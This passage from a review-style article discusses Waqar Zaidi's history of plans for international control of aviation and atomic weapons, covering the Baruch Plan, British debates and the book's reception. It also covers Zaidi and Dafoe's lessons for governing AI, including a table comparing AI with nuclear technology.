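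Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that he promised to eliminate the whole American stockpile, but only at the end of the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, which were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue, he argued. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the quarrel over the veto pointless, since a serious violation would leave the other states free to go to war whatever the Security Council did. They were right about enforcement, but the veto still had political value for Moscow, which could expect to be outvoted in most United Nations bodies.

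The Gromyko Plan had the opposite defect. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs almost at once, while a country that secretly built its own would have faced penalties only under its own laws.

### The British debate

Britain had been a junior partner in building the bomb, and the British debate was largely about how to respond to other countries' plans. In *A Blessing in Disguise*, Zaidi (2021) examines the press and prominent intellectuals across the political spectrum and finds that support for international control was liberal in character. His main examples of liberals are Arthur Salter and Bertrand Russell. He discusses Salter, who had directed the League's economic section, as a technocrat who trusted expert administration to do what diplomacy could not.

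Russell took a harsher position, a very pure form of liberal militarism. In his 1946 article "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War", he wanted a world government with a monopoly of the decisive weapons, and he was prepared to risk war to bring the Soviet Union into it. Zaidi finds that Russell was influenced by David Davies, who campaigned for an international police force.

Lord Hankey, secretary to the Cabinet from 1916 to 1938, represents the realists. In Zaidi and Dafoe's account, American realists found atomic weapons disturbing but did not believe the weapons had changed the nature of world politics, so they thought a country should negotiate from strength or not at all.

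The physicist Patrick Blackett gave the fullest criticism from the left in *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948). He argued that atomic bombs alone would not defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union, and that the Baruch Plan would have put that country at a disadvantage. His military argument also counted against Davies's and Russell's assumption that whoever held the most scientific weapons would prevail. If the bomb could not decide a war between great powers, a world authority that owned every bomb could not count on using them to keep the peace.

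### What carried over from aviation

Some of the same people and organizations worked on both causes. James Shotwell and Clark Eichelberger, two leading American internationalists, campaigned during the war for a United Nations air force and then worked on atomic control with the Carnegie Endowment's committee. Clement Attlee, who had backed an international air force in the 1930s, signed the November 1945 declaration on atomic energy as prime minister. The New Commonwealth Society and the American Commission to Study the Organization of Peace also took up atomic control after the war.

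Internationalists carried their arguments about aviation over to the atomic bomb. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor and campaigner for world government, used the idea of cultural lag to explain why the bomb had made national sovereignty obsolete, and Zaidi finds lag arguments among the atomic scientists as well. Internationalists also kept their faith in expert boards. Zaidi compares the Atomic Development Authority with earlier hopes for an Aerial Board of Control, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied heavily on internationalist scientists to staff the Authority and make it work. Some campaigners revived the idea of an international police force, now wanting the United Nations to keep atomic bombs and use them against aggressors.

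The plans were most alike in how they treated machines with both peaceful and military uses. The French had told the Geneva conference in 1932 that controlling bombers was useless unless the League also controlled large airliners, and the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants made the same argument about reactors. Both plans gave dangerous equipment to an international body and let states keep only what was unfit for war. Denatured fuel played the same role in the atomic plan as light civil aircraft did in the French one. In both plans, the distinction between dangerous and harmless equipment was weak. Soon after the Acheson-Lilienthal report came out, other scientists and General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, attacked its reliance on denaturing, and the report itself admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the process.

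Oppenheimer and Lilienthal could have reached their scheme from the physics of uranium without knowing about the French proposals, so the resemblance does not show that one plan led to the other. Bohr, Bush and Bush's colleague James Conant had recommended openness and international control in 1944 for reasons specific to the bomb, chiefly that other countries would soon be able to build one. Zaidi's claim that the aeroplane laid the foundation for responses to the bomb is well supported for Shotwell, Eichelberger, the New Commonwealth Society and Russell, where known people and organizations provide the link. For the official American plan, the evidence shows little more than a shared way of thinking.

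### What was new

Aircraft had been developing in public view for almost twenty years when Lord Robert Cecil proposed lending them to the League in 1922. The public learned of the atomic bomb, by contrast, in a single day. Until then, secrecy had confined discussion of its control to a small circle, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that serious thinking therefore began late.

Secrecy continued to shape the debate. Groves won arguments by pointing out that he had seen information his opponents had not. He usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and security rules kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from openly disputing such estimates. Most of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies could steal. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing it, though 90 per cent expected other countries to have the bomb before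 long. Support for international control dropped when news of Soviet spying broke in February 1946. The interwar air campaigners had not faced comparable secrecy, because a rival could count airliners at an aerodrome.

The American monopoly also changed the bargain. In 1932 several powers had bombers, so a League air force would have required each to give up its own. In 1946 the United States would have given up a weapon that nobody else possessed, while another state would have given up the chance to get it. But the United States had fewer than ten bombs in 1946, and the stockpile was so secret that military planners assumed 196 in a plan that January.

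Unlike the aviation schemes, which covered aircraft, factories and airfields, the atomic schemes also covered mines and raw materials, because nobody could make a bomb without uranium or thorium. Groves was already trying to corner the supply, and in December 1945 he claimed that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. International control of raw materials also affected countries that had no atomic programme to give up. India's delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, told the United Nations that India could not accept international ownership of atomic materials while oil remained in private hands, according to a report in the National Library of New Zealand.

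### The scientists and the older organizations

Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), the best-known history of the American campaign, focuses on the scientists who organized in the laboratories, lobbied Congress and explained the bomb to the public. In this account, atomic internationalism begins with them. Zaidi disputes this emphasis on scientists most directly in the case of Britain. He argues that the New Commonwealth Society and the United Nations Association did more to spread proposals for international control there than the scientists' associations.

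This is plausible for Britain, where the older bodies had branches, speakers and twenty years of practice. The United Nations Association was new in name but had grown out of the League of Nations Union. The claim is harder to support for the New Commonwealth Society, which had never had many members and whose publications, however numerous, may have persuaded few people.

The argument is weaker for the United States, and some of the best evidence against it comes from Zaidi's own work with Dafoe. Their paper gives scientists a central role in proposals for control between 1944 and 1946. It credits Oppenheimer with drafting most of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and including in it many ideas from the scientists' movement. He also had to teach other committee members how atomic energy worked. No lawyer at the Carnegie Endowment had comparable influence on American policy.

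But the scientists' influence was brief. The spy scandal and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared, and they were not part of Truman's inner circle then or later. They spent much of 1946 fighting for civilian control of atomic energy at home. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, thinks this left them little energy to examine the American plan for international control. Smith's history better explains where the official plan came from, while Zaidi's better explains why so many people found its assumptions familiar. The two groups overlapped, though, since the Carnegie committee consulted physicists.

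### Why there was no agreement

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' later atomic agency, the commission declared an impasse after more than 200 meetings. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, dates the commission's final report to May 1948 and the suspension of talks to November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August.

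Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that removing any one cause would probably not have prevented it. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed a grave threat to the Soviet Union. Any sequence of stages favoured one side, because only the United States had bombs. Many American officials wanted the weapon to offset the Soviet army in Europe, expected to stay ahead for years and did not much fear an arms race. Meanwhile, disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran were destroying what trust remained. By mid-1946 the Truman administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda, much as the French had done at Geneva.

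These causes were not equally important. A less vain negotiator than Baruch might have dropped the fight over the veto, and better information might have corrected Groves's estimates, but neither would have altered what Stalin wanted. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, examines Stalin's aims using cables from his files. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked permission to propose permanent inspection bodies within the framework of the Security Council, and Stalin approved two days later.

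Holloway doubts that the cables show Stalin moving towards a deal. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. He also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative was useful for that. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The recollection is late and Gromyko was defending his own record, but it agrees with what Stalin was doing at the time. Nobody offered Stalin a plan that demanded less at the start than Baruch's did, so it remains an inference, though a strong one, that he would have refused any plan.

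In his 1963 lectures, Lilienthal criticized the planners, himself included. He said the bomb had seemed so great a scientific breakthrough that he and his colleagues expected to make an equally radical one in human affairs. They had treated the atom as "a whole new order of problems" that took precedence over ordinary military and foreign policy, and had looked for a single solution. Wu similarly faulted American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.

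Lilienthal's criticism explains the design of the American plan better than its defeat, because even a more modest proposal would have faced a Soviet government determined to have the bomb and an American government in no hurry to give it up. His recollections also complicate Zaidi's thesis. Lilienthal and his colleagues believed they were facing an unprecedented problem, and if they were repeating arguments from the 1930s, most of them did not know it.

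## How the book has been received and used

### Prize, endorsements and citations

In 2022 Zaidi's book shared the Turriano ICOHTEC Prize, which the International Committee for the History of Technology gives to early-career historians. His university, LUMS, describes it in *Dr. Waqar Zaidi's Book has been awarded the prestigious International Committee* as a prize for the best first or early-career book in the field, though doctoral theses are also eligible. The other winner was Sébastien Pautet, for a thesis on Chinese technical knowledge in Enlightenment France, according to *Turriano-ICOHTEC Prize* (2022), a notice from the sponsor, Fundación Juanelo Turriano.

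The pandemic had reduced the competition to 12 eligible entries, about a third of the usual number, but the jury insisted in its published citation that the quality was high (ICOHTEC, 2022). It found Zaidi's book easy to read and very solid in its sources and method. It praised him most for connecting the history of technology with the history of international relations, which it thought were too often disconnected. It also described the book as a study of a failure that bears on the continuing problem of how to control dangerous technologies internationally while respecting the interests of different countries. The jury's claim that liberal internationalism "shaped the development of technology and infrastructure" is misleading, because the book is about what people proposed and believed, and most of the schemes it covers came to nothing.

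The publisher's page for Zaidi (2021) carries three endorsements under the heading "Reviews". Joseph Maiolo, a historian of the interwar arms race, calls the book a masterclass in writing the history of internationalism. Jenifer Van Vleck, who has written on American aviation, praises it for bringing together aircraft and atomic energy on both sides of the Atlantic. Adam Tooze, an economic historian, singles out the link between the interwar period and the Cold War, which is the most debatable part of the argument. None of the three criticizes the book. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, so these do not show whether specialists accept that ideas about aircraft prepared the way for ideas about the bomb. Critical reviews in journals would be better evidence.

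According to the same page, nine works cite the book. Some are on closely related subjects, such as an article by Tanfer Emin Tunc and Gokhan Tunc on American help in building Turkey's first international airport, and one by Ana Romero de Pablos on Spanish uranium in the 1960s. Zaidi himself wrote another with Marie Huber, an introduction to a set of articles on civil aviation in the Global South. Other citations come from people interested in governing newer technologies. Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier cite the book in a 2024 article on visions of global order since the First World War among transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to surpass human limits. Danielle Young cites it in a 2024 article on solar radiation modification (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), and Matthijs Maas cites it in a 2023 survey of writing on the governance of advanced AI. An author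 can cite a book for a single fact without adopting its thesis, so these citations show who found the book relevant but not whether they agree with it.

### Lessons from the Baruch Plan

The book's author note describes Zaidi as a research affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In March 2021, two months before the book came out, the institute's Centre for the Governance of AI published a paper by Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe that draws lessons for AI and other powerful technologies from the Baruch Plan and the years around it. Zaidi and Dafoe relied mostly on other historians' work, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*.

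Zaidi and Dafoe's most hopeful lesson is that governments sometimes adopt proposals that would normally look naive. This is more likely when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary international politics has broken down. Both conditions held in 1946. The public had just lived through a terrible war, the United Nations was new, and the scientists who had built the bomb had great prestige. Nobody made comparable proposals for any other weapon in the 1940s, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that the debate got as far as it did.

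Much of the support for international control was shallow. Truman and Baruch had at best a weak preference for it and dropped it when circumstances changed. Officials who cared mainly about American power had reasons to back it for a while, since it was popular and some of them thought the Baruch Plan gave away nothing important. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise advocates to build coalitions of people with different motives and to expect some of them to leave. Secretary of State James Byrnes failed to build such a coalition in late 1945, when he shut powerful and sceptical members of Congress out of his atomic diplomacy and they undermined it.

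A more surprising piece of advice is to look for officials close to retirement. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had wanted concessions from Moscow, such as freer internal government, before sharing any atomic information. In September 1945, just before he retired, he instead proposed a simple agreement in which the Soviet Union would not develop the bomb, and the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he may have wanted a legacy at little personal risk. The inference is weak because it rests only on Stimson and Byrnes. The advice also has a drawback, since Stimson was leaving office when someone needed to turn his idea into a workable policy. His memorandum had confused the Cabinet, and some members thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

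Zaidi and Dafoe warn that secrecy damages reasoning inside a government as well as trust between governments. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few bombs he had. People also sometimes took positions on secrecy for tactical reasons. Groves, who usually favored secrecy, supported publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project, days after Hiroshima to justify the project's cost and set limits on what people could discuss. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Leo Szilard and David Lilienthal, who usually opposed secrecy, complained that the report revealed too much, hoping to discredit military management of atomic energy.

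The paper advises technical experts to spend time on politics, which may do more good than a little extra research. The atomic scientists had the public's respect but made a poor impression on the people whose support they needed. After meeting some of them in 1946, the diplomat George Kennan reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after their first private meeting and kept him at a distance.

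Zaidi and Dafoe also want experts to have a central role in drafting proposals, but their own evidence gives a reason for caution. Oppenheimer brought the unworkable idea of denaturing into the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and the colleagues he had to teach about atomic energy were badly placed to question it. A better lesson might be that drafting needs several experts who disagree.

Public opinion could push governments towards cooperation, but it depended heavily on what people thought they were supporting. In an October 1945 poll, 67 per cent of Americans said the major countries should agree never to use atomic bombs, while only 17 per cent backed control through the United Nations Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend publicity campaigns and prominent supporters, but the spy scandal of 1946 showed that campaigners could not count on keeping the support they had won.

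### Whether better policymaking would have helped

Several of these lessons are about process, but Zaidi and Dafoe believe international control could have succeeded only in a very different world. It might have worked if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors, if the two powers had been equal in both conventional and atomic strength, or if that generation of leaders had been far more worried about an arms race.

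This weakens the practical advice. If the failure had so many causes, then wiser coalitions, less secrecy and politically skilled scientists would not have changed the result in 1946, and the episode is not evidence that they would change it elsewhere. It seems reasonable to hope that they matter where interests conflict less, but the evidence for that has to come from other cases.

Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that attempting cooperation carries risks. Talks could have revealed to Moscow how few bombs the United States had, and inspections could have given Washington targets for a preventive attack on the Soviet programme. Generals including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force before the Soviet Union had the bomb, as did the internationalists Ely Culbertson and Bertrand Russell.

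Zaidi and Dafoe's explanation of why the United States never attacked the Soviet Union complicates their own case for openness, because better information improves decisions only if the people who receive it want a peaceful outcome. The American public was tired of war, and the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and poor intelligence on targets. Many officials were also complacent because they thought the Soviet Union was many years from a bomb. They had little excuse for thinking it could not afford one, since Soviet output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the whole American bomb project, according to a calculation by Carl Shulman that appears in a footnote. Still, underestimating the Soviet Union may have helped to keep the peace, because credible news of its progress could have provided an occasion for war.

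### How AI differs from nuclear technology

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the atomic case because governments took the bomb seriously from the start, many people thought it threatened civilization, and rival states were racing to develop a complex and fast-moving science. They also acknowledged that the comparison fails in places, and the table lists the differences they saw in 2021.

| | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI |
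|---|---|---|
| Developers | States controlled and funded it | Mainly private companies, which will probably go on whatever governments do |
| Secrecy | Closely guarded, though the basic science was known | More international, widely held and public |
| Economic use | Of unclear value and confined to a few places | Already in use worldwide, with more potential and lower barriers to entry |
| Seeing the danger | Fairly easy | Accident risks are subtler, depend more on theory and can sound fantastic |
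| Preventing accidents | Probably easier, since bombs and reactors do not adapt | Probably harder, since AI systems are complex and adaptive |
| Verification | Others can observe tests and missile deployments, and the supply chain is easier to control | Harder |
| Military value | Levels off once a state can strike back after any attack | No obvious limit |

Most of these differences make AI harder to control than atomic energy, which states failed to control. Openness may be an exception, because it makes it harder for someone like Groves to win arguments with information nobody else can check. But it also means more people have the technology, so there is no single stockpile to hand over.

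The historical setting also differs. In 1946 the great powers had recently been allies in a catastrophic war, and everyone knew what the bomb had done to two cities. Governments may have to act on a future technology before its dangers have produced such an example. This matters for the paper's most hopeful lesson, because shock and crisis made radical proposals acceptable. However, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers of 2021 knew more about one another and had less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union. That judgement depends on relations between governments, which can change much faster than the technical differences in the table.

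Zaidi and Dafoe also warn about learning from one case ("n=1"). A single large shock could have changed how the episode ended, so its failure is weak evidence that international control always fails. They propose looking instead at many moments within the episode to see how people formed beliefs, reacted to news and planned. This is sensible, but the moments are not independent, because most involve the same few officials in the same crisis with the same bad estimates. Zaidi and Dafoe also concentrate on the United States, because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. They conclude that such episodes can offer inspiration and insight, but that none is "a clean analogy" for AI.

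### Aviation as a precedent

A second case would help with the problem of relying on a single example. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest in a footnote that the attempt to control aviation may be the "next best analogy", meaning another case in which great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology. In their conclusion, they recommend further study of the aviation talks at the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932, the naval treaties of the 1920s and the 1925 protocol against chemical weapons. The footnote cites Zaidi's 2011 article on aviation, but the paper does not cite the book or use its argument that one ideology connected aircraft to the bomb, so the link to AI governance here rests on the analogy alone. Sales copy for Zaidi's book goes a little further, describing it as relevant to growing interest in governing technologies such as AI.

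In some ways aviation is a closer match to AI than atomic energy is. Like AI, aircraft had obvious commercial value and were already in use in many countries when governments debated their control. The danger that airliners could be converted into bombers delayed disarmament at Geneva, and American commercial ambitions limited regulation at Chicago. Anyone trying to control AI could meet both obstacles. The atomic case shows them less clearly because no atomic industry existed yet. Aviation is a poor guide to verification, though, because aircraft were easy to count.

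However, aviation and atomic energy may not be two separate cases. If Zaidi is right that the aeroplane laid the foundation for responses to the bomb, some of the same people tried similar remedies twice, and the second failure adds less evidence than an unconnected one would.

The book also suggests a different explanation of why radical plans were taken seriously in 1946. The paper mainly attributes this to the shock of the bomb and the crisis left by the war, whereas the book emphasizes that internationalists had spent 25 years familiarizing people with the idea of handing dangerous machines to a world organization. On the paper's account, people who want international control of AI should have proposals ready for a crisis. On the book's account, a crisis would help them little unless campaigners had prepared the public and officials long before.
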